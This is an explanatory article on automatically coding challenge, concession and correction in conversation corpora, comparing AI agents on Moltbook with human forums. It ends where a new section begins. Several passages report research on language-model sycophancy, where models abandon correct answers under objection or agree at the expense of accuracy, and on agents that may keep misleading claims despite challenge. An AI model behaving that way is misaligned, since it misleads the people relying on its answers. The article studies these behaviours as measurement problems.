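# Coding challenge, concession and correction automatically in large conversation corpora

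## What challenge, concession and correction are, and how they are counted

Challenge, concession and correction are discourse acts, which are things a speaker or writer does with a message, as distinct from its topic. Linguists and social scientists have long labelled these acts in transcripts by hand. Software now does much of the labelling, in collections of text (corpora) that run to millions of messages. Some of the newest corpora come from AI agents, which are programs that use a large language model (LLM) to read, decide and post.

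The following invented exchange contains all three acts. Ana tells two friends that the last bus back from Friday's walk leaves at 18:40. Ben answers, "Are you sure? The timetable at the stop shows nothing after six." Ana replies, "You're right, I had the Saturday times open. The last one on Friday is at 17:50."

A challenge disputes an earlier message or demands justification for it, and Ben's message does both. A concession grants some or all of an opponent's point, as Ana does when she says "You're right." A correction replaces something said earlier with a version presented as right, as Ana's last sentence does. Ana corrects herself, but it would also have been a correction if Ben had supplied the 17:50. Repair is a wider term for any attempt to resolve the trouble a challenge raised, including clarification and added evidence. If Ana had replied with a photograph of a newer timetable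 showing the 18:40, that would have been a repair without a concession.

Even in this short exchange, the acts are hard to count. Ana's second message contains two acts, so a scheme that allows one label per message misses one of them. "Are you sure?" can also be just a request for information, and scholars disagree about when a question becomes a challenge.

### Why researchers count them

These acts are only the visible part of how a group finds and fixes its errors. If Ana had quietly checked the timetable and turned up early, she would have fixed the error without leaving anything to code.

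There is decent evidence that the talk itself helps. In *DeliData*, Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos (2021) gave 500 small groups the Wason card selection task, a logic puzzle in which people choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Each person answered alone, chatted with the group, then answered again. Performance improved after the chat in 64% of the groups. Among the groups that finished with a correct answer, 43.8% had no member who had been right alone. Some of the improvement may have come from having a second try at the puzzle, but the 43.8% is hard to explain as people copying a member who already knew the answer.

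Builders of multi-agent AI systems rely on the same mechanism when they have several models answer a question, read one another's answers and object, hoping that one agent will catch what another missed. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) labels the errors in 3,211 such debates that ended on a wrong answer and 500 that ended on a right one. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of the debates in each set. Failures to recover from an error appeared in 94% of the failed debates and 37% of the successful ones. Part of that gap is built into the label, since a debate that ends on a wrong answer has almost by definition not recovered. The more telling result is that successful debates contained reasoning errors just as often as failed ones.

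On public forums, no designer arranges the debate, and agents meet whatever objections other agents post. Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?*, argue that correction in such settings increasingly comes from peers rather than a central evaluator, so misleading behaviour could persist despite objections if agents respond weakly to challenge. They therefore propose using counts of challenge and repair to measure whether AI agents can check one another.

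A count of concessions can include mistaken ones, in which an agent gives up a correct claim. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), a study of how language models revise their answers under peer pressure, found that models do not reliably both reject misleading peer answers and accept useful corrections. Agents in a forum with many concessions could be abandoning correct claims as readily as false ones, and a reader could not tell this from the count alone.

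The counting procedure can also change a result substantially. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, replayed 100 of the DeliData groups with language-model agents, one per participant, each starting from that participant's own first answer. The study measured full agreement, which is not one of the three acts, but the same caution applies to counting them. The human groups agreed 24% of the time if a silent member's last recorded selection counted as a final answer, and 57% of the time if only people who had posted counted. About a fifth of the people never posted, while the agents almost always did. Under the first rule, agents running in an ordinary chat mode agreed more often than the humans by 62 percentage points. The gap was 34 points in the 45 groups where every human had posted, so the scoring rule had nearly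 doubled a real difference.

### From a thread to a published difference

To get from raw threads to a claim such as "agents challenge each other less than people do", researchers have to define challenge, choose a unit to code, choose a coder, validate the coding, calculate a rate and compare that rate between agents and people.

A codebook sets out the definitions, decision rules and examples that coders use to label challenge, concession and correction. Even small rules can change the counts. For example, the DeliData codebook has labels for disagreement and for reasoning, and gives reasoning priority over other labels. A reply that disagrees and explains why therefore counts as reasoning, so the disagreement count is lower than a casual reader would expect.

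The unit is the stretch of conversation that receives a code. It can be a sentence, a turn, a thread, or a challenge episode (a challenge and whatever follows it). Ana and Ben's exchange has three messages, one of which is a challenge, so the share of units containing a challenge is one third when coded by message and 100% when coded by thread.

A trained person can then assign the codes, or a cue list can, by treating certain words or phrases as signs of an act. A classifier can learn the act from labelled examples, or a researcher can prompt a large language model with the codebook and use it as an LLM annotator. These coders fail in different ways. A cue list containing "that's wrong" and "disagree" misses Ben's challenge, while one containing "are you sure" catches it but also catches everyone who used the phrase only to ask a question.

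Validation means checking the automatic coder against a hand-coded sample, a set of items labelled by trained people. The researcher then turns the codes into a rate by choosing what to divide by. Concessions per message and concessions per challenge are different quantities. In a forum where nobody objects to anything, the first will be near zero and the second may be undefined.

The last step is to compare the agents' rate with the humans', as a difference or a ratio. A crude procedure can distort this comparison even when the same one is used for both groups, as a small table shows.

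### Precision, recall, specificity and prevalence

Suppose trained people label 1,000 replies from one forum and find 100 challenges. An automatic coder reads the same replies and marks 125.

| | Really a challenge | Not a challenge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder marks it | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Coder leaves it unmarked | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of marked units that contain the act (80 of 125, or 64%). Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of units containing the act that the coder marks (80 of 100, or 80%). Specificity is the share of units without the act that the coder leaves unmarked (855 of 900, or 95%). Prevalence is the true share of all units that contain the act, here 10%. The coder's count would put prevalence at 12.5%, which looks like a tolerable error.

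If the same coder is run on a second forum, where only 20 replies in 1,000 are challenges, it finds 16 of them at 80% recall. At 95% specificity, it also wrongly marks 49 of the 980 ordinary replies. It therefore marks 65 replies, or 6.5%, as challenges, when the true rate is 2%. Challenges are five times as common in the first forum as in the second, but the coder marks less than twice as many there. Precision falls from 64% to about 25%, although recall and specificity are unchanged. An analyst who measured precision on the first forum and assumed it held for the second would conclude that about 42 of the 65 marks were correct.

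The general relation is:

share marked = recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

When an act is rare, the second term is much larger than the first, and most of the cases the coder reports are false positives. The example is also optimistic, because it assumes the same recall and specificity in both forums. A cue list written for human speech may well have different error rates on text that agents write.

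### Moltbook, Reddit and PTT

Moltbook is a discussion site for AI agents. Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026, and Meta bought it that March. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes how it works. Agents register with an API key, a code that lets a program use the site directly, and then post, comment and vote in topic communities called submolts. Many of the agents run on OpenClaw, which is open-source software. Most are mainly used elsewhere, as personal assistants or coding tools. People may read the site but are not supposed to post.

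The site grew fast. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) mapped who replied to whom, using data collected about five days after launch, and found a few prominent hubs and little reciprocity. Conversations that seldom run in both directions offer few chances to observe challenges or answers, which is a problem for anyone planning to count them.

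"Agent" here means an account on Moltbook, though it is disputed how independently these accounts act. The journalist Reece Rogers showed in February 2026 that a person could post directly by copying the commands the agents use. Researchers at the security firm Wiz found that month that 1.5 million registered agents belonged to only 17,000 human owners. In any Moltbook corpus, a person may have written some of the "agent" text or given instructions that the agent followed closely.

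Reddit, the site Moltbook imitates, is a large, mostly English-language forum of topic communities called subreddits. Users can reply to a post or to any comment beneath it, so replies nest. PTT is a Taiwanese bulletin board with thousands of topic boards, mostly in Mandarin. Students at National Taiwan University founded it in 1995. Comments appear in a flat list below each post, and each has a tag showing whether the commenter pushes the post up (推), boos it (噓) or stays neutral (→).

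### Two comparisons of agents with people

Zhang and colleagues compare Moltbook with Reddit. (An earlier version of the paper was titled *Do Agents Repair When Challenged — or Just Reply?*) Their Moltbook snapshot runs from 28 January to 17 February 2026. The Reddit data comes from an archive of 592 million comments in 50 subreddits, and the main analysis uses only comments from 2018 to 2021 to limit the amount of machine-written text. But a cap of 3 million comments per subreddit leaves two of the five communities with data from 2018 alone and two more with data from only 2018 and 2019.

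The comparison uses five pairs of communities, each matching a submolt with a subreddit. Two pairs, philosophy and todayilearned, share a name. The other three are looser matches. They pair ponderings with r/Showerthoughts, builds with r/buildapc and, most loosely, ai with r/science. To qualify, a submolt needed at least 750 replies to other comments, and its five busiest authors had to have written less than half of those replies. The second condition ruled out the technology submolt, where five accounts wrote 78.5% of such replies and any result would have described those five.

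In the first round of coding, software searches replies to comments for cues from a list, such as "source?", "that's wrong" and "disagree", and counts each match as the start of a challenge episode. In Moltbook's philosophy community, for example, 22,009 comments include 1,520 replies to other comments, and 171 of those replies contain a challenge cue. The software then checks whether anyone replied to the challenge, whether the challenged author came back, and whether a later message contains a repair cue, such as "to clarify", "my mistake" or "fair point".

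LLM annotators were later used to check the cues. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each read 1,005 Moltbook episodes and 500 Reddit episodes and judged whether any substantive repair had occurred, using a broader definition than the word list. This tests the repair cues well but the challenge cues less, because the episodes were still selected using the cue list. A separate hand-coded sample of 265 items tests the challenge cues and includes replies that the cue list did not flag.

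*Do AI Agents Gossip?* (Hua, Lin and Hsieh, October 2026) introduced the comparison with PTT. It started from a different question, whether agents gossip, defined as evaluative talk about an absent third party. Its measure of challenge is whether replies go along with a post's praise or criticism of that person.

Their Moltbook snapshot covers the site's first seven weeks, to 16 March 2026, and their PTT corpus holds 1.3 million posts from six busy boards between 2004 and 2024. Claude Sonnet 5 picked out the gossip posts. Claude Opus 4.8 then read the threads beneath them and coded each reply as align, challenge, neutral addition, solicit (pressing for more details) or off-topic. Under the codebook, the model judges a reply by its net effect on the thread's consensus, so a sarcastic joke at the target's expense counts as aligning with a critical post. The model was also instructed to ignore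 PTT's push and boo tags. Two people independently coded a subsample for each stage, including 80 replies for the challenge codes.

The model coded 278 threads. These were all 103 eligible Moltbook threads with at least one retrieved comment, and a random sample of 175 PTT threads with at least three comments each. The minimum was higher for PTT, and a thread with more comments has more room for someone to object. Half of the PTT threads also come from a single board, Boy-Girl, which is about relationships.

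The two Moltbook snapshots give different sizes for the site. Zhang and colleagues report about 7.9 million posts in three weeks, while Hua and colleagues report about 2.1 million in seven. The mismatch matters less for the challenge rates, because both teams compute them within selected communities or threads rather than over all posts. But it is a reason to distrust any figure that uses all Moltbook posts as its denominator.

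The word "challenge" also means different things in the two studies. In the Reddit study, it is an objection to another comment. In the PTT study, it is opposition to the opening post's judgment of a person, wherever in the thread it appears. Neither study counts all three acts separately. Zhang and colleagues count concession and self-correction as repair, and Hua and colleagues' codes for replies include neither.

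Hua and colleagues chose PTT as the human baseline instead of Reddit, which shares Moltbook's language and layout. Moltbook copies Reddit's design, so comparing the two would mix differences between the speakers with the agents' imitation of a shared template. PTT avoids this problem, but it is in a different language from Moltbook and covers twenty years of human conversation, compared with seven weeks of agent conversation.

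## Coding schemes and the boundaries between acts

The two Moltbook studies use "challenge" in different senses, and the research traditions behind them differ even more. No widely used scheme has exactly the acts of challenge, concession and correction. Researchers designed those schemes for other purposes, such as explaining how speakers deal with a misheard word or helping a booking system follow a customer's request.

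### What the main traditions count

Conversation analysts study recordings of ordinary talk in detail. Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks described how speakers deal with trouble in speaking, hearing and understanding in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (1977). They preferred the word "repair" to "correction" because a correction implies that somebody made an error and somebody replaced it. Many of the repairs in their recordings do not fit that description. For example, one speaker stops to search for a forgotten name, and another changes "the bell" to "the doorbell" in mid-sentence, though "the bell" was not wrong. Speakers also leave some plain errors uncorrected.

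Schegloff and colleagues separate starting a repair from completing it, because different people often do the two. In one recording, a speaker claims to be home by one ten on certain days. The listener repeats, "One ten?" The speaker changes the time to two o'clock and explains that one ten is when class ends. Listeners who stepped in usually pointed to the problem like this and left the speaker to fix it, even if they clearly knew the answer.

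Self-correction was far more common in these recordings than correction by others, partly because speakers get the first opportunity to fix their own words. Forum writers can correct themselves before they post, which leaves no trace, so rates of self-correction in speech are a poor baseline for any forum, human or agent. This tradition's idea of repair also doesn't cover changes of opinion, which are not trouble in hearing or understanding, so a speaker who gives up a claim in a dispute has not necessarily repaired anything.

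General dialogue-act standards are meant to label everything people do in a conversation. DAMSL, which Allen and Core published in 1997, has labels for accepting or rejecting all or part of a proposal, and one for correcting a slip of the tongue. According to *DIT++ Taxonomy of Dialogue Acts, Annotation Scheme, and DiAML*, a later taxonomy borrowed act types from DAMSL and now shares its definitions with ISO 24617-2, the international standard.

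The ISO standard has 56 functions, including agreement, disagreement, correction and self-correction, but not challenge or concession. Anyone counting challenges has to combine the disagreements with some of the questions. Some functions are also very broad. "You misunderstood me" and "The bus leaves at six" both get the function "inform", and only a further label, for the aspect of the conversation that the message deals with, shows that the first concerns a misunderstanding.

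DialogBank's *ISO 24617-2* lists what else coders mark, including the sender, the addressee and the earlier acts on which a new act depends. Coders need the links to earlier acts to tell whether someone is correcting their own words or another person's. *The ISO Standard for Dialogue Act Annotation, Second Edition*, by Bunt, Petukhova and colleagues, proposes changes that would make these links more accurate.

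Argument-based schemes start from claims and reasons. Inference Anchoring Theory, which Katarzyna Budzynska and Chris Reed developed, connects the moves in a dialogue to the arguments they produce. It distinguishes a question, which asks for someone's view, from a challenge, which asks for the reasons for it. If Ben asks Ana why she believes the bus leaves at 18:40 and she says she checked the timetable, his challenge makes her answer an argument for her claim.

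Musi, Ghosh and Muresan (2018), in *ChangeMyView Through Concessions*, studied Change My View, a subreddit where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. They define an argumentative concession as three moves: one speaker makes a point, another acknowledges that it is valid, and the second speaker then puts forward a potentially contrasting point. The typical form is "You are right, but".

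A concession in this sense is a step in an argument and need not involve giving way. The comments in the study all came from people trying to change the poster's mind, so a high count would mean that persuaders often grant something before they disagree. Posters on Change My View separately record when they change their minds, by awarding a symbol called a delta to the comment that persuaded them. Musi and colleagues found these concessions about equally often in comments with and without a delta.

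Schemes for online disputes are closer to what a forum study needs. In 2017, Amy Zhang, Culbertson and Paritosh proposed a set of coarse discourse acts for Reddit that includes agreement, disagreement and negative reaction, but not concession or correction. De Kock, Stafford and Vlachos, in *How to Disagree Well* (2022), labelled the tactics that editors use in Wikipedia disputes. Their rebuttal labels range from personal attacks to refuting the central point, and conceding has a separate label. Grading the rebuttals is useful because a forum could have many challenges, most of them insults.

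Other researchers study grounding, the process by which speakers make sure they understand each other. Mohapatra, Hassan and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational Grounding*, applied a scheme by David Traum to dialogues in which two people solve a task together. In this scheme, a repair corrects or completes earlier words so that the listener interprets them as intended. Changing something the pair have already settled does not count as a repair.

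Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, use related categories for conversations between people and language models. Their example of a repair is a user who explains that the program should have been in JavaScript, not Python. They place disagreement with an opinion under "next turn", the ordinary continuation of a conversation, because someone who disagrees has evidently understood. Under such a scheme, even a forum full of bitter arguments could therefore be counted as highly successful.

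Language teachers need finer distinctions among corrections. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Act Patterns in GenAI-Mediated L2 Oral Practice*, coded 70 sessions in which Chinese teenagers practised English with a voice chatbot. A recast restates the learner's sentence in the right form without comment. A prompt signals an error and leaves the learner to fix it. An explicit correction points out the error, explains it and supplies the right form. The chatbot produced 169 prompts and 78 explicit corrections, so a rule that required a correction to contain the right answer would have missed the prompts. These corrections concern grammar and wording, but people also prompt each other about facts, as Ben did when he told Ana that the timetable showed nothing after six.

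| Scheme | Nearest to challenge | Nearest to concession | Nearest to correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational repair | Repair started by a listener | None | Repair that replaces an earlier item |
| DAMSL | Reject; reject part | Accept part | Correct misspeaking |
| ISO 24617-2 | Disagreement; some questions | Agreement | Correction; self-correction |
| Inference Anchoring Theory | Challenging; disagreeing | Agreeing | No separate label |
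| Change My View concessions | The contrasting point after "but" | Granting an opponent's point before "but" | None |
| Coarse acts on Reddit | Disagreement; negative reaction | Agreement | None |
| Wikipedia dispute tactics | Several grades of rebuttal | Conceding | No separate label |
| Traum's grounding acts | Request for repair | None | Repair |
| Human–LLM grounding | Some clarifications | None | Repair |
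| Language classroom | Disagreement | Agreement | Recast; prompt; explicit correction |

Coding schemes cover concession less well than challenge or correction. Most have no category between agreement and disagreement, so a researcher who uses one to count concessions will mostly count agreement, including agreement between people who never differed.

### One exchange, three counts

A short invented thread shows how much the counts can differ. Ana posts on a walking club's forum that Carl, the organiser, is careless because he put the wrong bus time in a notice. Ben asks, "Which notice?" and Ana says she means the one on the club's page. Ben then writes, "Good point, that time was wrong, but the bus company changed the timetable on Tuesday, after he posted it." Dee replies to Ben, "Wednesday, not Tuesday. And Carl did the same thing in March." Finally, Ana answers Ben's objection: "You're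 right, he couldn't have known. 'Careless' was unfair."

The table shows the six messages coded in three ways: as conversational repair, by Zhang and colleagues' definitions (applied by hand without their word list), and by Hua and colleagues' codebook.

| Message | Conversational repair | Zhang and colleagues | Hua and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ana criticises Carl | – | – | Opening judgment |
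| 2. Ben asks which notice | Starts a repair | – | Neutral addition |
| 3. Ana specifies the notice | Self-repair | – | Left out of the figures |
| 4. Ben grants a point and objects | – | Challenge | Challenge |
| 5. Dee corrects the day and adds a complaint | Repair by another | Challenge | Align |
| 6. Ana withdraws her criticism | – | Repair | Left out of the figures |
| Total | 2 completed repairs | 2 challenges, 1 repair | 1 challenge in 3 counted replies |

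Dee's message gets opposite codes in the two Moltbook studies. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, it is a challenge to Ben because it disputes what he wrote. Hua and colleagues' coder would mark it as aligning with the post because it supports Ana's original complaint about Carl. In a long argument between two camps, most messages would be challenges under Zhang and colleagues' definition, but only those from the camp opposed to the post would be challenges under Hua and colleagues'.

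Ana's last message is the only one in which anyone changes their mind. Zhang and colleagues would count it as a repair. Hua and colleagues leave the original poster's replies out of their figures because they want to know how other people receive the judgment. That is reasonable for studying gossip, but their figures therefore cannot show whether a challenge persuaded the person who made the claim.

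### One label or several

Coders also need to know how many labels they may give a message. The ISO standard, *Language resource management* (2012), allows several functions for the same unit. He et al. allowed up to two labels per turn, and their coders assigned 6,957 labels to 4,922 turns. With one label per turn, they would have lost at least 2,035 of these, or 29%.

Single-label schemes are easier to apply, and the shares of the labels add up to 100%. But they need a priority rule for messages that contain two acts, and that rule can create a false difference between groups. Suppose people and agents each write 100 replies that disagree, and people give reasons in 60 of theirs and agents in 90. If a codebook gives reasoning priority over disagreement, as the DeliData codebook does, coders will record 40 disagreements for the people and 10 for the agents. The agents will appear to disagree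 a quarter as often as the people, although both groups disagreed equally often and the agents only gave reasons more often.

Hua and colleagues' scheme also gives each reply one label, but it labels mixed messages by their overall effect on the discussion. This works fairly well for "Good point, but" if the researcher only wants to know which side the reply supports. However, nobody can recover the concession from the codes.

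Allowing several labels per message creates a different problem, because longer messages can collect more of them. In *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting*, Yuan, De Kock and Leckie (2026) used a language model to label each sentence from a list of 50 verbs, such as "agreeing" and "criticizing", and a message received every act found in any of its sentences. If agents write longer comments than people, they could have more challenges per message simply because they wrote more sentences.

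The safest way to code challenge, concession and correction is to make a separate yes-or-no decision for each act. A message such as Ben's objection can then count as both a challenge and a partial concession, and the count of one act does not depend on how often the other occurs.

### Challenge or sincere question

The shortest messages are often the hardest to code. "Are you sure?" can express doubt or ask for reassurance, and "Source?" can come from a sceptic or from someone who wants to read more. Zhang and colleagues define a challenge as a reply that contests the correctness, evidence, meaning or appropriateness of an earlier message, and they count requests for justification as challenges. Hua and colleagues treat questions of fact as neutral. "Source?" could therefore be coded as a challenge in the first study and as a neutral addition in the second.

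The rules of Change My View require every direct reply to a post to challenge some part of the poster's view or ask a clarifying question. If a researcher counted all questions as challenges, nearly every direct reply would be a challenge, and the count would measure little more than whether people followed the rules.

The distinction in Inference Anchoring Theory gives a workable rule. A question is a challenge if it asks for the grounds of a claim, or if the message also gives a reason to doubt the claim. It is an ordinary question if it asks only for a missing detail, as Ben's "Which notice?" does. His earlier "Are you sure?" was a challenge because he went on to mention the timetable. By itself, "Are you sure?" would fit neither category, and coders should mark it as unclear instead of guessing. The researcher can then report the challenge rate with and without the unclear cases.

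Coders should apply this rule without reading the answers. If a study is going to measure how often challenges receive answers, the answers must not help decide what counts as a challenge. Looking ahead would also treat the two forums differently, because Moltbook challenges rarely receive a reply and coders could use later messages to settle doubtful cases far more often on Reddit. An answer often reveals how the other person took the question, so doubtful cases are harder to settle without it. Shaikh and colleagues' coders had trouble with a similar distinction, and much of their early disagreement was over whether a question sought clarification or simply followed up on what came before.

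### Concession or politeness

"Good point, but" may concede something or only soften an objection. Musi and colleagues had a related problem when they asked crowd workers to identify concessions. In a pilot round, workers included points that no other speaker had made, such as objections the writer had imagined and facts that everybody accepted. The researchers then explained in the instructions that phrases such as "of course" tend to introduce common knowledge, while "I agree" and "I understand" refer to something another person said.

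In one of the remaining difficult cases, a commenter did not believe that a war had been worth the suffering, but thought it "a little disingenuous" to claim that nothing positive had come of it. The workers marked this as a concession. Musi and colleagues disagreed, because the commenter was specifying how far the criticism went, not partly agreeing with the other person.

A coder can test for a concession by writing down the point the speaker grants and checking that the opponent had made it. Ben's "Good point, that time was wrong" passes because Ana had claimed that. If he had written only "Good point, but" followed by an objection, and the coder could not tell which point he meant, the coder would label it politeness. This test is stricter than Musi and colleagues' definition, which also accepts positive remarks such as "You have noble goals, but there are very real downsides", where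 the speaker praises the opponent's goals without granting any claim the opponent made.

It also helps to record whether the speaker kept, narrowed or gave up their own position, because a search for concessions as Musi and colleagues define them can miss speakers who give way. Ben's objection contains a concession under their definition because he grants a point and then argues against Ana, keeping his own position. Ana's last message does not, because she gives way without making a contrasting point.

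A loose rule for coding concessions would probably make agents look more willing to yield than they are. Shaikh and colleagues found that language models produce many explicit acknowledgements, which coders could then count as concessions.

Irony also makes acts harder to code. Yuan and colleagues give the example of someone who writes "Yeah, you're right" in a heated argument and then suggests that the other person should be free to redefine words at will. They instructed the model to label what a listener would take the writer to mean, so it recorded "disagreeing" and "criticizing". A person coding that sentence without the rest of the argument could easily record agreement.

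### Self-correction or correction by another

If Ana corrects a bus time after Ben objects, Ben prompted the correction and Ana supplied it. Labelling this either self-correction or correction by another hides one person's part. Schegloff and colleagues' distinction between starting and completing a repair solves this. Coders should record who raised the problem and who provided the replacement in separate fields.

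That gives four combinations. Ana may notice the error and fix it herself, or fix it after Ben questions it. She may say she is unsure of the time and get it from Ben, or Ben may give the right time without being asked. Only the cases where Ben raises the problem are evidence that group members check each other. A high rate of unprompted self-correction is good, but it could occur in a forum where nobody reads anyone else's posts.

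The measured repair rate on Moltbook depends considerably on who may complete a repair. Zhang and colleagues' LLM annotators could count a useful response from any participant as a repair. The researchers also calculated a stricter rate, which counted a repair only if the challenged author returned and made it, and the exchange continued for at least two comments after the challenge. Under GPT-5.4's coding, the stricter rule lowered the rate from 47.4% to 34.4% on Reddit and from 2.4% to 0.40% (4 of 1,005 episodes) on Moltbook.

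Reddit therefore lost about a quarter of its repairs and Moltbook lost more than four fifths. Four episodes are too few to support a precise ratio between the sites, but they suggest that much of the little repair on Moltbook either came from bystanders or did not develop into an exchange.

### Correction offered or correction accepted

In one of Schegloff and colleagues' recordings, a boy counts "six, eleven, eight" during a game of water tag. Another child repeats "eleven" as a question, and the boy says "eleven" again. When a third child asks, "Eleven?", he says "seven". The other children prompted him twice before he corrected himself.

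Coders who count offers and acceptances together would get three corrections from that game. The two should be counted separately. Somebody makes an offer by supplying a replacement, or by signalling an error and leaving the original speaker to find the replacement. The original speaker accepts only by later adopting the new version, either stating it or relying on it. If Ana wrote, "I'll leave the pub at half past five, then", she would have accepted Ben's 17:50 without saying he was right.

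Mohapatra and colleagues' types of acknowledgement help with weaker signs of concession. A listener can say "okay", repeat the information, use it, or move on to something else. In their scheme, all four can show that the information got through, with repetition the strongest evidence and moving on the weakest. In a dispute, "okay" may show only that the person read the correction. Moving on shows even less, since people also change the subject to avoid admitting a mistake.

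Coders should count silence as neither acceptance nor rejection. A person may return to Reddit and reply hours later, whereas an agent may never see the correction. If coders record silence as rejection, the agents will appear stubborn even though no one knows how they would have responded.

### Broad repair and net push

The broad definition of repair that Zhang and colleagues gave their LLM annotators includes clarification, self-correction, concession and added evidence, but also substantive engagement with the criticism and acknowledging that the topic has shifted. An author who returns to defend a false claim at length could therefore be credited with a repair.

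This suits Zhang and colleagues' question, which was whether agents answer objections at all, but the result is not the share of errors that anybody fixed. The definition has a large effect even on human data. GPT-5.4's figure of 47.4% for Reddit uses the broad definition. Zhang and colleagues' narrow measure, which looked for listed phrases in a direct reply from the challenged author, found repair in 2.6% of Reddit episodes on average. The samples and detection methods also differed, so the definition does not account for the whole gap.

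Hua and colleagues' "net push" rule classifies a reply only by which way it moves the thread's consensus. The codebook's criterion is "direction of momentum, not propositional identity", so a new accusation against the same person counts as alignment even if it is unrelated to the original one. Defending the target or attacking the post's author counts as a challenge. A balanced reply is a neutral addition.

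The rule handles indirect disagreement well, which is useful on PTT, where people often make their point with a joke, but applying it can take difficult judgment. In one thread about insurance fraud at a group of maternity clinics, several people condemn the company. Someone then calls it a fine company and asks what there is to convict, since more births would help a country with a low birth rate. Hua and colleagues present this as a challenge to the consensus. Another reader might take it as sarcasm at the company's expense, which the codebook would count as alignment. Both readings are plausible, so the code depends on which one the coder chooses.

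Hua and colleagues also count some concessions as challenge and others as alignment. If a commenter who had criticised Carl admits that Ben has a point, the message goes against Ana's post and counts as a challenge. If Ben admits that Dee has a point about March, his message supports the post and counts as alignment. The broad definition of repair would include both, if each came in response to a challenge. A forum could therefore have plenty of repair by one measure and very little challenge by the other without the studies contradicting each other.

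### Whether yielding was warranted

The wording of a concession does not show whether it was justified or a capitulation, in which the speaker gives up a true claim. Capitulation is a particular concern with language models because of sycophancy, their tendency to agree with whoever they are talking to at the expense of accuracy.

Tests of sycophancy use questions with known answers, so researchers can tell whether a changed answer is a correction or a new error. The researcher records the model's first answer, has a user or another agent object, and then scores the final answer. Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues did this with mathematical and medical questions in *SycEval* (2025), calling a change towards the right answer progressive and a change towards a wrong one regressive. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* also tested changes in both directions, because a model that never changes its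 answer would score well if tested only with misleading ones.

Suppose two agents each answer 200 true-or-false questions, and each gets 120 right. A third agent then objects to every answer, and the first two each reverse 70 of theirs. The first reverses 30 right answers and 40 wrong ones, so it finishes with 130 right. The second reverses 5 right answers and 65 wrong ones, so it finishes with 180 right. Both have a concession rate of 35%, but the objections led to a gain of only 10 right answers for the first agent and 60 for the second.

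| | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers abandoned | Concession rate | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 30 of 120 (25%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 35% | 130 of 200 |
| The other agent | 5 of 120 (4%) | 65 of 80 (81%) | 35% | 180 of 200 |

These tests also score the model's answer rather than polite wording. They count a silent switch to a new answer as a change, but not a "You're right" followed by the old answer.

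Forum researchers can borrow only part of this method, because much of the discussion on a philosophy forum is about questions with no verifiable answer, such as whether Carl was careless. They could still check who was right when an agent conceded a factual claim, such as a bus time, and report the results for that subset. The subset would not represent the whole forum, but it would show whether the agents in it gave up false claims more often than true ones.

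Truth is also an imperfect standard for judging whether yielding was warranted. If Ben had posted a convincing photograph of an outdated timetable, Ana could reasonably have accepted his correction, even though it made her answer worse. Scoring only final answers would penalize her for this. Judging whether she yielded for good reasons requires a second code for the evidence she had at the time.

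### What a scheme without a challenge category hides

Shekkizhar and Earle (2026), in *Interaction Theater*, wanted to know whether agents on Moltbook respond to the content of posts or just write text beneath them. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 sort 2,000 comments into six categories. It labelled 28.0% as spam, 22.2% as off-topic, 16.7% as self-promotion, 13.2% as substantive, 11.5% as on-topic and 8.2% as generic affirmation. The researchers had oversampled some kinds of comment based on word overlap with the post, so these percentages don't represent Moltbook as a whole.

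None of the six categories is specific to challenges, concessions or corrections. A careful objection would probably be coded as "substantive" and a brief one as "on-topic", alongside comments that agree. These two categories make up 24.7% of the sample. If they contain all the challenges, challenges could make up anywhere from 0% to 24.7% of the sample, and the published shares can't narrow that range.

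Even the 24.7% is not a firm upper limit. A comment like "Source?" contains almost nothing that links it to the post, so the annotator could have coded it as off-topic. The annotator also judged each comment alongside the post, without the comment it answered, so a relevant reply disputing another agent's comment could have looked irrelevant.

The categories also cover agreement and disagreement unequally, with one for empty praise (generic affirmation) but none for empty disagreement. Readers of the results could conclude that Moltbook's agents flatter each other and never argue, even though the scheme had no way to record an argument.

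None of this undermines the study's main finding, which is about relevance and new information. Half of the sampled comments were spam or off-topic, and separate measures of word overlap and meaning also showed that many comments had little to do with the post. A researcher could test whether the agents were also failing to challenge one another by showing the annotator the message that each of the same 2,000 comments answers and adding a yes-or-no question about whether the comment disputes it.

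## Units, reply links and denominators

Before labelling a comment as a challenge, researchers have to decide where the unit begins and ends and which earlier message it answers. They also have to choose how long to allow for an answer, whose answers count, and which denominator to use. In the published Moltbook data, some of these choices make the gap between agents and people several times larger, and one reverses it.

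### Cutting messages into units

Segmentation, or dividing a conversation into units, is hardest in speech. *Dialogue Act Modeling for Automatic Tagging and Recognition of Conversational Speech* describes recorded conversations in which one turn could contain several utterances, and one utterance could run across turns when the listener murmured something in the middle.

Written messages have clear boundaries, but one message often contains several acts. In *A Wizard of Oz Study Simulating API Usage Dialogues* (2021), programmers used Slack to ask for help from a virtual assistant that was really a person. Single messages often expressed several intentions or answered several earlier messages, so the researchers started a new segment at each new intention.

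That rule suits Ben's "Good point, that time was wrong, but the bus company changed the timetable", which contains two acts in one sentence. But coders have to identify the acts before they can divide the text into units, so a coder who is quick to see a separate concession also adds a unit to the denominator. Suppose agents and people each write 100 messages and make 20 challenges, and coders split the agents' messages into 300 segments and the people's into 150. The challenge rate per segment is then 6.7% for the agents and 13.3% for the people, although both groups made the same number of challenges per message.

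Both Moltbook studies code whole comments, which avoids the problem of deciding where each unit begins and ends because the platform sets the boundaries. But if a PTT user spreads one objection over three short comments, counting by comment gives three challenges instead of one.

### Which message a reply answers

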